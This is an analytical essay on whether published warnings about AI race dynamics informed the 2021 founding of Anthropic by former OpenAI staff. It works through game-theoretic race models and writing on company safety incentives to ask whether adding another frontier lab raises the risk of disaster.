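# Anthropic's founding in 2021: did knowledge of AI race risks guide the decision?

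## What was decided in 2020 and 2021, and why is it called a test?

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company based in San Francisco that makes the Claude family of AI models. Seven former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded it in early 2021. They wanted to put safety first while building large and capable AI systems themselves. Several researchers had already published warnings that competition between AI developers would reduce safety. The founders moved in the same circles as those researchers, and some of the warnings came from their own colleagues. The founding therefore serves as a test of whether knowing in advance how an action might add to a danger changes what people do.

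### The departure and the launch

In May 2020 OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a language model, meaning a program that learns from a very large body of text how to continue whatever a user types. OpenAI called it the most powerful language model to date. Soon afterwards the company launched its first commercial product, an interface (API) that let outside developers send text to its models and build services on the replies.

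On 29 December 2020 OpenAI (2020) announced, in *Organizational update from OpenAI*, that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving after nearly five years. He had worked on GPT-3 and its predecessor. Staff had heard the news at a meeting earlier that month. In the announcement, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, looked forward to "a collaborative relationship", and Amodei told coworkers that they all shared the goal of safe artificial general intelligence. Amodei and "a handful of OpenAI colleagues" were planning a new project. They had told OpenAI that it would probably involve less product development and more research. Former employees have since given a less friendly account, according to Nolan (2026) in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*. They say the group left mainly because it did not trust OpenAI's leadership on safety, and some add that Amodei and Altman did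 not get on.

Financial Express' *How seven OpenAI defectors built Anthropic into a trillion-dollar AI contender* (2026) lists the seven founders as Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Jared Kaplan, Chris Olah, Sam McCandlish, Tom Brown and Jack Clark. Safety was a large part of several founders' work at OpenAI. According to The New Indian Express' *Five things to know about Anthropic*, Dario Amodei ran both the safety team and a team on scaling laws, which describe how models improve with more training data and computing power. Daniela Amodei had been vice president of safety and policy.

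Others left too, though the count depends on whom one includes. AI Business counted eleven people in *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million*, while Tech Brew counted the two Amodeis and around 12 more in *Ex-OpenAI employees create Anthropic, an AI safety and research startup*. The departures came over several weeks, and outsiders pieced them together in public. In *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, a discussion thread on LessWrong, an internet forum that regularly discusses AI risk, commenters added Tom Henighan and Ben Mann, then Nicholas Joseph and Amanda Askell, whose LinkedIn profiles suggested exits in January and February. One commenter took the news as a sign that OpenAI was worse for AI risk than they had thought. Another wondered what research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) was left there, and someone replied that Jan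 Leike had just joined OpenAI to lead it.

The New Indian Express puts the new company's launch four weeks after the exits, and Anthropic itself dates its founding to the beginning of 2021. The public heard little until 28 May 2021, when *Anthropic raises $124 million to build more reliable, general AI systems* (Anthropic, 2021) described Anthropic as "an AI safety and research company". Tech Brew calculated that the sum was 6.5 times the average for a first large funding round. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has since spoken of mixed feelings about the venture, led the investment. The other investors included Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook; Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google; James McClave; and the Center for Emerging Risk Research.

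Anthropic said it would spend the money on "computationally-intensive research" into large-scale AI systems that people could steer, interpret and rely on. It planned to make large models more reliable, develop tools to see what happens inside them, and bring human feedback more tightly into how developers build and release them. Dario Amodei said the goal was research advances that would let the company build "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems" and then deploy them for people's benefit. The company expected to concentrate on research "in the immediate term". The words "more capable" and "deploy" suggested that it also intended to build and release more powerful systems, though a reader in 2021 could fairly have taken it for a safety institute with an unusually large computing budget.

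### Three decisions, one of them in dispute

Founding Anthropic involved three decisions that the founders could have made separately: to leave OpenAI, to start their own organisation, and to make it a frontier lab, which is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the highest capability then available. People who argue about the founding tend to treat these decisions as one.

Leaving OpenAI did not commit anyone to building anything. Paul Christiano, a senior alignment researcher, also left that winter, but he did not join Anthropic and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group. Leaving did affect risk, since it took safety-minded people out of the company that then had the strongest language model, and it is debatable whether they would have done more good by staying. But a warning about competition between labs does not make clear what an employee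 who has lost confidence in the management should do.

Starting an organisation is not the main issue either. The founders could have set up an institute that studied models, published on safety and advised governments, and left the training of the largest systems to others. Hardly anyone worried about AI risk in 2020 thought there was too much safety research. But such an institute would have had limited access to the largest models. OpenAI's interface let customers send text to GPT-3 and read the reply, but it did not let them examine the model's internals, where much of what the founders wanted to study was. Kaplan later told Vox that safety research is "very, very bottlenecked by being able to do experiments on frontier ...". That is a reason to have access to such models, but it is a reason to build them only if no one else will grant access, or if access on someone else's terms is not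 enough.

The warnings apply directly to the decision to make the organisation a frontier lab, because it adds a competitor. That decision is also the hardest of the three to pin to a date. Anthropic did not promise in May 2021 to match or beat OpenAI's models, and some of its early work was on small models. Its later funding and products show the direction more clearly. CNA's *Anthropic's path from AI startup to industry-defining IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised a further $580 million in April 2022, which it said would go towards large-scale experimental infrastructure, and released Claude in March 2023 in direct competition with OpenAI. Claude 3 followed a year later, and the company said its strongest version outperformed the best models of OpenAI and Google on various benchmarks.

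The founders included people who had built GPT-3 and measured the scaling laws. They knew better than almost anyone that capability came from size, and that each step up in size would cost more than the last. When they raised $124 million for "computationally-intensive research" on "more capable, general" systems, they had very likely at least accepted the prospect of working at the frontier. Plans do change as money arrives, so the company may have drifted into running a frontier lab without anyone deciding to in 2021, but Amodei has not described it that way. In a November 2026 essay quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei recalls concluding that the size of the risk depended on developers' choices, so that the question was "not just whether to build AI, but also how". The dispute over the founding is mostly about whether to build it.

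### What the warnings were about

The danger here is race dynamics, the pressure on competing developers to move faster and spend less on safety because rivals might get ahead.

Suppose two labs each have a new model nearly ready, and each would like three more months to test it. If only one waits, it loses customers, investors and perhaps its best researchers to the other. Waiting also does little for safety, because the rival's less tested model is in use anyway. The managers of both labs reason this way and cut the three months to one, though both would have preferred that both wait. This can happen even if nobody is reckless, and a lab that wrongly believes its rival is close will cut its testing too.

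Anthropic's own business figures show the pressure. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, more than 80 percent of its revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, and the company told investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" relative to less constrained competitors. In November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. WPXI reported that the delay was called "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A few weeks of extra caution can therefore use up a good part of a company's lead.

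These figures are from 2026. In early 2021, only a few organisations could train a model like GPT-3, and there was no mass market for chatbots. If anything, this makes the founders' decision more important, because adding a serious competitor to a field of two or three plausibly changes a contest more than adding one to a field of nine. A new entrant also had more room to influence how the others behaved, for better or worse.

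### Why this founding and not an earlier one

DeepMind and OpenAI, both founded before Anthropic, also had founders who took the long-term dangers of AI seriously. DeepMind was founded in London in 2010 and later bought by Google. OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015, partly out of concern about leaving advanced AI to Google. Either lab could also be used to test whether warnings restrain people.

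We would learn less from the answers, because we can't test whether a warning restrains people who never received it. In 2010 there was a small literature on the dangers of advanced AI in general, but hardly any on competition between companies to build it, and there were hardly any such companies. OpenAI is a closer comparison. The first formal model of an AI race appeared in 2013, two years before OpenAI began, so its founding differs from Anthropic's only in degree, though the difference is large. By the end of 2020, researchers had extended that work, and some, including OpenAI employees, had written about how AI companies might cooperate to avoid cutting corners. People in the founders' circles were also asking whether OpenAI, a safety-minded lab, might be increasing the risk, as others would soon ask about Anthropic. In August 2020, four months before the departures, someone published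 a post titled "Will OpenAI's work unintentionally increase existential risks related to AI?", and the LessWrong thread on Amodei's exit links to it.

The founders had worked for years at a lab founded to make AI safe and beneficial, and they had come to doubt it. They could draw on that experience, as well as their reading, to understand the incentives such companies face, and did not have to rely on a mathematical model.

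They also had a choice. They were among the most sought-after researchers in the field, and Christiano, a colleague with similar concerns, took a different path. If their only options had been to build frontier models or give up working on AI, their decision would show little about the effect of their knowledge. All this makes the founding a fairly clean test of strategic knowledge, meaning what is known about how an action such as founding a lab changes the overall risk from AI. But it is a single case, and personal quarrels and ordinary ambition were also involved.

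### Two readings

On the failure reading, the founders knew the warnings and understood that competition erodes safety, but added a competitor anyway. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, comes close to this view in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), where it backs a statement that Anthropic warns of the dangers of self-improving AI "yet races to build it first".

On the support reading, the founders weighed the warnings, and what was known favoured founding Anthropic. Powerful AI was coming whether or not they took part, so it was better to have some developers at the frontier who cared about safety and might influence the rest to follow. Anthropic calls this "a calculated bet" in a passage that Lawfare quotes.

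Both statements were made after the founding, so they are evidence of how people argue about Anthropic now, not of what anyone was thinking in January 2021. In both readings, the founders knew of the danger. The readings differ on what that knowledge gave them reason to do and whether it influenced their decision.

Anthropic, a small research company in 2021, is now one of the leading frontier AI developers. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) describes it as neck and neck with OpenAI. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after a record offering that valued the company at around $1.5 trillion. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) calls it the first publicly traded frontier AI company. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that advanced AI could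 pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

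## What did formal models of an AI race imply about adding another lab?

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the first formal model of an AI race, models how much safety each team would give up to be first to build a powerful AI, and how the risk changes when more teams join. The Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, published the report in October 2013, and a journal version followed in 2016. In most of the cases it covers, an extra team makes a disaster more likely. The exceptions are narrow, but a defender of Anthropic's founding might reasonably cite them.

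### The 2013 model

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely. Each team also chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s, the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster that hits everyone.

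A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e, or enmity, is how bad the team thinks a rival's success would be. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who builds the AI so long as it works, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's working AI as bad as a disaster.

The maximum µ measures how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. A team that drops all its precautions adds 1 to its score, while the gap in capability between two teams can be as large as µ. If µ = 1, the least capable team can match the most capable, fully careful team by dropping all its precautions. If µ = 4, doing so closes only a quarter of that gap.

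Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team would gain by changing only its own. In the simplest version of the model, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

Since nothing distinguishes the teams in advance, they all choose the same safety level s. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε.

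- Its chance of winning goes up by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to the team and losing is worth (1 − e)s, so the difference is es and the expected gain is ε × es/µ.
- It already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster. The expected cost is ε/n.

As long as the gain is larger than the cost, every team has a reason to cut. They stop when es/µ = 1/n, which gives

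s = µ/(en)

if µ is smaller than en, and full safety otherwise. The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en).

Raising n, the number of teams, makes each team less likely to win, and so less likely to be the one whose missing precautions do the damage. Each team therefore has less reason to take precautions, even though the gain from skipping them is es/µ however many teams there are.

### Adding a third team

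If µ = 1 and e = 1, two teams each choose s = 1/2 and the risk is 50%, while three teams each choose s = 1/3 and the risk is 67%. These values were chosen for convenience, and the percentages are not estimates of any real danger. But in this version of the model, an extra team always raises the risk if the teams choose less than full safety. The increase gets smaller with each added team. A fourth team raises the risk from 67% to 75%, while a tenth raises it only from 89% to 90%.

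For a third team to leave the risk unchanged, the product en has to stay the same, so enmity (e) has to fall by a third, from 1 to 2/3. That is a demanding condition because e describes all the teams. Even if the newcomer is friendly, the two teams already in the race would still have to mind a rival's success a third less than before.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest ways to reduce enmity, such as building trust, sharing discoveries and agreeing on common aims. They also advise encouraging teams to merge. They think splitting a team would help only in very specific situations, and would require some way to make the two halves forget each other's capabilities. Anthropic's split from OpenAI did not meet that condition, because its founders took their knowledge of OpenAI's models with them.

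### What the teams know about each other

In another version, every team knows every team's capability. The most capable team always wins, and its level of safety depends on its lead over the runner-up, Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake only by dropping its own safety below s − Δ. It would then get roughly s − Δ, compared with (1 − e)s if it lets the leader win, so it does better by overtaking whenever es is larger than Δ. The leader prevents this by choosing s = Δ/e, or full safety if its lead is big enough, so a smaller lead can mean more risk. Adding teams narrows the lead on average, because the expected gap between the top two of n teams is µ/(n + 1). For µ = 1 and e = 1, a third team raises the risk from 67% to 75%.

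With two teams, the risk is 67% if they know each other's capabilities and 50% if they know nothing. Without this information, a team sets its precautions with an average rival in mind, but a team that sees a rival just behind it knows that being slightly less careful may decide who wins. Some teams will see that they are far ahead and take more care, but in these cases that doesn't happen often enough to compensate. Armstrong and colleagues found that ignorance was always at least as safe as either kind of knowledge they studied.

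The exception to the rule about extra teams comes from a version in which each team knows only its own capability. A team with capability x then chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), up to full safety, so weak teams cut corners and strong teams don't need to. If µ = 4 and e = 0.5, a team in a two-team race cuts corners only if its capability is below 1.5. The stronger team wins, so there is danger only if both are below 1.5. The probability of that is (1.5/4)², or 14%, and a disaster follows in a third of those cases, for a total risk of 4.7%. With three teams, each is under slightly more pressure to cut corners, and the cut-off rises to 2. But all three must now fall below it, which has a probability of (2/4)³, or 12.5%. A disaster follows in a quarter of those cases, for a total risk of 3.1%. The third team makes it more likely that at least one team is capable enough to choose full safety.

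The benefit soon runs out. With the same values a fourth team leaves the risk at about 3.1%, and a fifth pushes it back up to 4.0%. It also disappears if the teams can see each other, as the formulas show:

| What the teams know | µ | e | Risk, two teams | Risk, three teams | Risk, four teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 75% |
| Every team's capability | 1 | 1 | 67% | 75% | 80% |
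| Own capability only | 4 | 0.5 | 4.7% | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| Every team's capability | 4 | 0.5 | 12% | 17% | 22% |

A defender of the founding could plausibly argue that µ was high in 2021, because capability came mainly from computing power and talent, and a lab gained little by skipping safety work. But the exception also requires that labs can't judge each other's strength, and Anthropic's founders knew OpenAI's capabilities about as well as anyone did. OpenAI knew less about Anthropic's, so the actual situation was between the last two rows of the table.

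The finding about information also depends on the assumption that luck plays no part in the race. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) let the weaker side win some of the time. Their decisiveness parameter is 0 when the result is pure luck and grows without limit as the stronger side becomes certain to win. The 2013 model is the extreme case in which the stronger side always wins. With µ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, knowing a rival's capability was more dangerous than knowing only one's own when decisiveness was above about 6, and less dangerous below that. They expect decisiveness to be high when people understand well how effort turns into results. The scaling laws gave AI labs that kind of understanding.

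### The decision to enter

Armstrong and colleagues listed several possible refinements in a footnote, including different levels of enmity for different teams and a race that unfolds over time, but they did not mention letting teams choose whether to enter. Their model takes the number of teams as given, whereas the founders had to decide whether to join the race.

Their formulas can be extended to an outsider deciding whether to join the race. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) reuses the model to study a promise by AI companies to share very large profits, and it gives each team's expected payoff. If there is no disaster, each of the n teams has a 1/n chance of winning and getting 1, and otherwise gets 1 − e. We can compare this with an outsider who watches two teams race and gets 1 − e if the winner's AI works. Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, and µ is low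 enough that the teams cut corners. The outsider's expected payoff is then (1 − e) × µ/(2e) from staying out and (1 − 2e/3) × µ/(3e) from joining as a third team.

Staying out and joining are worth the same to the outsider at e = 0.6. Below that, the outsider does better to stay out. With µ = 0.5 and e = 0.5, for example, staying out is worth 0.25 and joining is worth 0.22. Above 0.6, the outsider does better to join, even though joining raises the risk for everyone. With µ = 1 and e = 1, staying out is worth nothing and joining is worth 0.11, but joining raises the risk of disaster from 50% to 67%.

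On these assumptions, people had a reason not to start another frontier lab if they would have been fairly content to see OpenAI or DeepMind succeed, and a reason to start one if they would have hated it. The founders might say that neither describes them. Their reported distrust of OpenAI on safety is a belief about how careful a rival will be, and the calculation cannot account for it because every team in it ends up equally careful.

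### An entrant that cares more about safety

A defender of the founding would probably reject this assumption first, because Anthropic was meant to be a different kind of competitor.

Suppose that an entrant has no enmity and only wants to avoid a disaster. It faces one careless rival, which keeps its safety at 0.3 whatever the entrant does. Assume also that µ = 1 and that neither team knows anyone's capabilities. If the entrant chooses complete safety, it has less than a 5% chance of building the AI first. Its best choice is a safety level of about 0.63, which raises that chance to 22%. Even an entrant with perfect motives therefore gives up more than a third of its precautions for a real chance of winning. Whether its entry reduces the total risk depends on how likely it is to win and on how the rival reacts, and this calculation leaves out the rival's reaction.

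Emery-Xu and colleagues found the same pressure when players differed in how much they mind a disaster. They had countries in mind, and assumed that democracies mind disasters more than autocracies do. In their model, a democracy chooses less safety against an autocracy than against another democracy.

The pressure is even stronger in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025). In the 2013 model only the winner's precautions matter, but here every player ends up with a working product, and the least restrained product determines the risk for everybody. A player that is more careful than the most reckless one therefore weakens its own product without making anyone safer. So in equilibrium all the players choose the same level of restraint, however different their preferences, and the preferences of the most reckless player alone determine which levels can last. A careful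 newcomer would lower its restraint to that level too.

Other results are more favorable to the founders' decision, but they depend on the careful lab being able to commit itself to caution. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. According to the account of this work from UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of them teach, rivals slow down if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously. A government project that puts safety ahead of speed can have a similar effect. Anthropic's defenders hope for something close to this from a safety-minded lab, but a private lab, unlike a government project, has to keep investors and customers, so it needs some other way to make its caution credible.

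Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimated how much one lab's restraint can reduce the risk of catastrophe. In the model, three labs each use half their computing power for research on more capable models, and the risk is 75%. If one lab cuts that research almost to nothing, the other two reduce their share only to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. If a rule made all three cut to the same level, the risk would be 6%, so one lab acting alone achieves 27% of the rule's benefit. In some versions of the model, a small amount of restraint by one lab makes the others speed up. This happens when the prize for winning is small compared with the rest of what each company stands to gain.

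### More than one round

In the 2013 model, the race happens once and competitors cannot respond to each other. Real labs release one AI system after another, watch each other and sometimes change course. Two formal models from before Anthropic's founding allowed for this. In *To regulate or not* (2019), developers choose in each of many rounds whether to pay for precautions or skip them and move faster. The model was meant as a baseline for testing regulation. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) includes a chance that others discover a developer's carelessness, in which case nobody adopts its product and it earns nothing. This gives a lab a commercial reason to be careful, which the 2013 model lacks.

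The models that follow came out after the founding, so they can help us judge whether the decision was good but not what the founders could have known. Several cover labs that are behind, as a new lab usually is. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), two players learn over time and decide when to use a risky technology. If they are only moderately hostile, the one that is behind holds back unless it catches up, so the risk is lower while the gap lasts. If they are very hostile and the one behind is fairly capable, it gambles, and the risk falls once it has caught up. Anthropic and OpenAI look more like the moderately hostile pair. If so, this model gives Anthropic a reason to stay some way behind the frontier, and its founding as a research company would be less worrying than its later decision to compete with OpenAI's best models.

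People also take more risks when they fall behind, at least in a laboratory game. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of players chose repeatedly between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of one and a half steps, which increased their own risk of a setback. Neither raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% nor players' measured attitude to risk made a significant difference to how often they chose the unsafe move. Their position in the race and what happened in earlier rounds mattered more. Players risked only their own progress, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have held back to avoid hurting others.

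Theorists disagree about whether a shared catastrophe would restrain the labs. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it would not. If a rival's failure would ruin a lab as thoroughly as its own, waiting doesn't protect the lab, so the prospect of catastrophe doesn't affect when it deploys. A bigger catastrophe only increases the range of situations in which players deploy despite a bad expected result for themselves. This applies to a race that is already under way, with a rival that will continue regardless. Tan contrasts it with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the players choose before the race starts and mutual restraint can last if the harm from misaligned AI is larger than the advantage of going first.

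Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a more hopeful result by letting two firms adjust their speed at every moment. In their model, safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and the danger grows as the leading firm gets further ahead of that knowledge. Suppose each firm's profits grow by 20% a year if both race, and safety knowledge advances at half their top speed. Slowing to the pace of safety knowledge then lowers each firm's profit growth by 10 percentage points. Both do better by slowing down together if racing carries an effective risk of disaster above 10% a year. Of the two patterns, only racing can last when the risk is low enough, either can last in a middle range, and only restraint can last when the risk is high.

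Tan differs from Fudenberg and Koh mainly on whether stopping changes what the rival does. Someone who thinks it doesn't will see little point in staying out of a race. The same question comes up between countries. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) has two players choose between racing and a moratorium. In some situations, the leader would pause while the laggard sprints to catch up. According to an opinion piece in The New Indian Express, this ends when the laggard comes to expect more harm from a catastrophe.

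Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes restraint harder to keep up, contrary to the 2013 result. A firm that can hide its progress for a while can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Knowing too much about rivals makes teams reckless in a single race, but over many rounds it lets them check that the others are still holding back.

### Shared safety research

A new lab might reduce the risk even if it never wins, by publishing safety research that its rivals can use. The 2013 model can't represent this, because each team chooses only its own level of safety and nobody discovers an easier way to achieve it. *Who's Driving?* (2025) makes the related criticism that the 2013 model has no mechanism for keeping cooperation stable. The paper also argues that the usual logic of an arms race can reverse when one developer's safety investment makes others' more valuable.

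But better safety methods don't always make a race safer. Stafford and colleagues found that players may respond by using more dangerous versions of the technology than they otherwise would. Below a certain level of safety, this can more than cancel the improvement. Gan found a similar but weaker effect. Making safety research more productive lowered the risk, but the labs then raced faster, which cancelled between 26% and 34% of the gain. These results suggest that a lab that publishes good safety research still helps in many cases, but by less than it might expect.

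Sharing can also be part of a bargain. In *The IAEA Solution*, a leader gives a laggard some of its technical discoveries, and in return the laggard agrees not to pursue a dangerous kind of technology. The pact sometimes holds without anyone to enforce it. In 2021 this would have meant OpenAI giving outside researchers enough access to its models that they didn't need to build their own.

### Does an extra lab still raise the risk?

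Most of the later models keep the number of competitors at two. The ones that vary it do not agree.

In Gan's model, the risk of catastrophe is 53% with two racing labs, 75% with three, and 81% with four or five. Gan fitted the model to the 75% figure, which came from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the increase in risk is much more informative than the exact percentages. For these figures, Gan also assumes that the total danger at a given speed is the same however many labs are racing. If each new lab instead adds its own danger, each lab may slow down as others join, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan worked out, up to five labs.

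Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that more firms mean more risk. In their model, the industry has a fixed pool of resources, and dividing it among more firms shifts resources from safety towards speed. Above a certain number of firms, they all keep racing even though each expects building the technology to do it more harm than good. A firm that dropped out would still suffer if another firm caused a disaster, so it may as well try to win.

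An earlier model by Polborn, who also co-wrote the 2026 paper, implies the opposite. In that model, a single developer is safest, two are the most dangerous, and each further competitor makes the race slightly less reckless, provided that nobody values winning more than they fear a catastrophe. In one example, where a small advantage matters a lot, the risk of catastrophe is about 42% with two players, 39% with three and 35% with four. These figures are for the best equilibrium, but there is always another in which everyone is totally reckless.

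The reason is that a player with many rivals is less likely to beat them all, so it gains less from loosening its restrictions a little, while its own destruction is just as bad however many others die with it. In the 2013 model, a team's precautions count only if it wins, so a larger field makes them less likely to matter. In Polborn's model, any player that loosens its restrictions more than the others puts everyone at risk, whether or not it wins.

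This may be closer to how AI companies work, since several of them have powerful models in use at once and any of those could cause harm. But Polborn also assumes that extra products at the same level of restraint add no danger of their own, which is hard to believe of companies that each have their own security and make their own mistakes. The small benefit of a third competitor in this model also doesn't depend on its concern for safety, so an equally reckless newcomer would reduce the risk by just as much.

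## What had been written by 2021 about company incentives and safety-minded labs?

Between 2015 and 2020, several people wrote about two questions that the 2013 race model does not answer: why the pressures that keep carmakers and drug companies fairly careful would fail with AI companies, and whether a company founded for safety reasons would behave differently. Some of them worked at OpenAI, and others were criticising it.

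### Why an AI company might spend too little on safety

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) argues that the usual commercial reasons to make products safe are weaker for AI. Companies usually have three such reasons: customers pay less for dangerous products, courts can make companies compensate people they harm, and regulators can fine them. All three authors gave OpenAI as their affiliation, and Amanda Askell later joined Anthropic.

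Customers can't easily tell how safe an AI system is. Even the developers of a large neural network don't fully understand how it reaches its decisions, so they may be overconfident about its safety. Waiting to see which products fail is a poor plan for buyers if the first serious failure is irreversible.

Courts work best when a harm is easy to trace and small enough to pay for. AI may harm people who never bought the product, or do diffuse damage that nobody can trace to one company, such as making people trust online sources less. A company also can't pay out more than it has, so it may give too little weight to the worst outcomes. Regulators would need to understand the technology in detail, and a company that dislikes one country's rules can generally move to another. If AI improved in a sudden leap, one company might get so far ahead that customers and courts could do little about it.

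Drug companies also gain by reaching the market first, and Askell and colleagues ask why they haven't raced each other to the bottom on safety. The answer they find most plausible is that regulation, liability and market pressure have raised the minimum level of safety to one most people accept. On this account, the harm an extra competitor does depends on the rules it enters under. In 2019 they found little regulation aimed at AI.

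### A problem of trust between companies

Without those outside limits, AI companies face a collective action problem. They would all be better off if they all took care, but each expects to gain by taking less care. Askell and colleagues say a company "cooperates" if it keeps its spending on safety at an acceptable level. It can do that and still compete hard on everything else.

They identify five factors that make companies more likely to cooperate. The examples below come mostly from OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a summary for general readers that Jack Clark, later a founder of Anthropic, helped write.

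| Factor | When a company is more willing to take care | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | It expects its rivals to take care too | Companies disclose what they spend on safety |
| Shared upside | Everyone gains more if all take care | Fraud specialists from different companies compare methods |
| Low exposure | It loses little if it takes care and a rival doesn't | A manufacturer that kept using lead solder could not sell in the EU, so it was no threat to those that switched |
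| Low advantage | It gains little by cutting corners while others take care | A non-standard USB connector doesn't fit most devices |
| Shared downside | Everyone loses more if all cut corners | After the Three Mile Island accident, the US nuclear industry set up its own inspection body |

The factors come from a simple calculation. Suppose two companies each get 4 if both take care and 1 if neither does. A company that takes care alone gets 0, and one that cuts corners alone gets 5. If a company thinks its rival will take care with probability p, it expects 4p from taking care and 5p + (1 − p), or 4p + 1, from cutting corners. Cutting corners is better however much it trusts the rival. Now suppose a regulator's fines reduce the payoff for cutting corners alone from 5 to 3. Taking care is then better whenever p is above one half. At a payoff of 2, p only has to be above one third. (The payoffs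 are invented, but the rule for comparing them is the one Askell and colleagues use.)

Askell and colleagues leave open whether the number of developers matters, but their rule suggests one way it could. A company that needs to be more than 50% sure its rival will take care, and is 60% sure, will take care itself. If a second rival appears that it trusts equally, the chance that both rivals take care is only 36%, so if one careless rival is enough to spoil the outcome, the company cuts corners. It would have to be about 71% sure of each rival to keep taking care. A newcomer that everybody trusted completely would change nothing. Anthropic's founders knew OpenAI's managers well, which could have helped, but reportedly distrusted them on safety.

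Trust can also grow or collapse, because a company that sees another trust it more has reason to return that trust, and suspicion spreads the same way. Companies that deal with each other repeatedly have more reason to cooperate than companies that deal only once, so Askell and colleagues think their one-round calculation is probably too pessimistic.

They recommend four strategies:

- correct false beliefs about AI development, such as the belief that companies' interests conflict more than they do;
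- work together on shared research problems, including safety methods and common tests;
- let outsiders see more of how companies develop AI, short of releasing private data or easily misused systems;
- reward high safety standards with praise, money, law or early access to new computing hardware, and penalise low ones.

They also had some evidence from other industries on whether companies can regulate themselves. The nuclear industry's inspection body has a better reputation than Responsible Care, a similar scheme in the chemical industry, perhaps because a government regulator backs it and can impose real penalties. AI had no such regulator in 2019.

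A new lab could have followed all four strategies, and so could OpenAI without a new lab.

### Good motives and the value of being first

Askell and colleagues treat companies as if they cared only about profit, though they say they don't believe this. They regard it as a worst case, because the other motives of people at AI companies, such as wanting to help others, "will rarely push against" responsible development. If so, a lab whose founders care a great deal about safety should do better than their analysis predicts.

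That may be true of most motives, but fear of AI is an important exception. People who fear AI may also fear what happens if somebody else builds it first, and the more they trust themselves over their rivals, the more reason they have to hurry. The 2013 model represents this as enmity. Askell and colleagues mention in a footnote that higher enmity would make cooperation harder, but they do not connect it to the claim about motives. A founder who leaves a company because its leaders seem careless is more likely than most to have this reason to hurry, which is unrelated to profit.

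The other assumption is about first-mover advantage, which is what a company gains by being first with a new kind of product. It might sign up customers before anyone else, or hire scarce researchers. But a company that comes later can copy the leader's research and learn what customers want, and Askell and colleagues cite work arguing that latecomers often do better overall. They analyze what they call "more pessimistic scenarios", in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage, but don't predict whether this will be true of AI.

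If being first brings little advantage, companies have less reason to rush, and one more lab does less harm. But it also matters less whether a careful lab is first. Someone who starts a frontier lab because they believe the first to build powerful AI will shape the future is assuming a large first-mover advantage, which is when an extra competitor is most dangerous. Other reasons for starting one, such as studying large models or setting an example, avoid this problem because they don't require the lab to be in front.

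### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that the last stages of building artificial general intelligence (AGI) would become a race with no time for precautions. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

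The clause makes sense in theory. In the 2013 model, having one fewer competitor usually lowers the risk, and a company willing to help a rival win can't have much enmity towards it. Askell and colleagues cite the clause as a step companies can take when the race between them is close.

But the clause leaves OpenAI to judge whether a rival is safety-conscious enough and likely to succeed within two years, and it names nobody outside the company who could enforce the promise. It also doesn't cover a careless rival, which OpenAI would presumably keep racing. And it applies only near the end of the race, so a new lab with no product in 2021 would have been far from triggering it.

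The clause made starting a safety-minded lab look somewhat less dangerous, since OpenAI might step aside if the new lab did well. But that reassurance depended on trusting OpenAI's leaders, and Anthropic's founders reportedly didn't.

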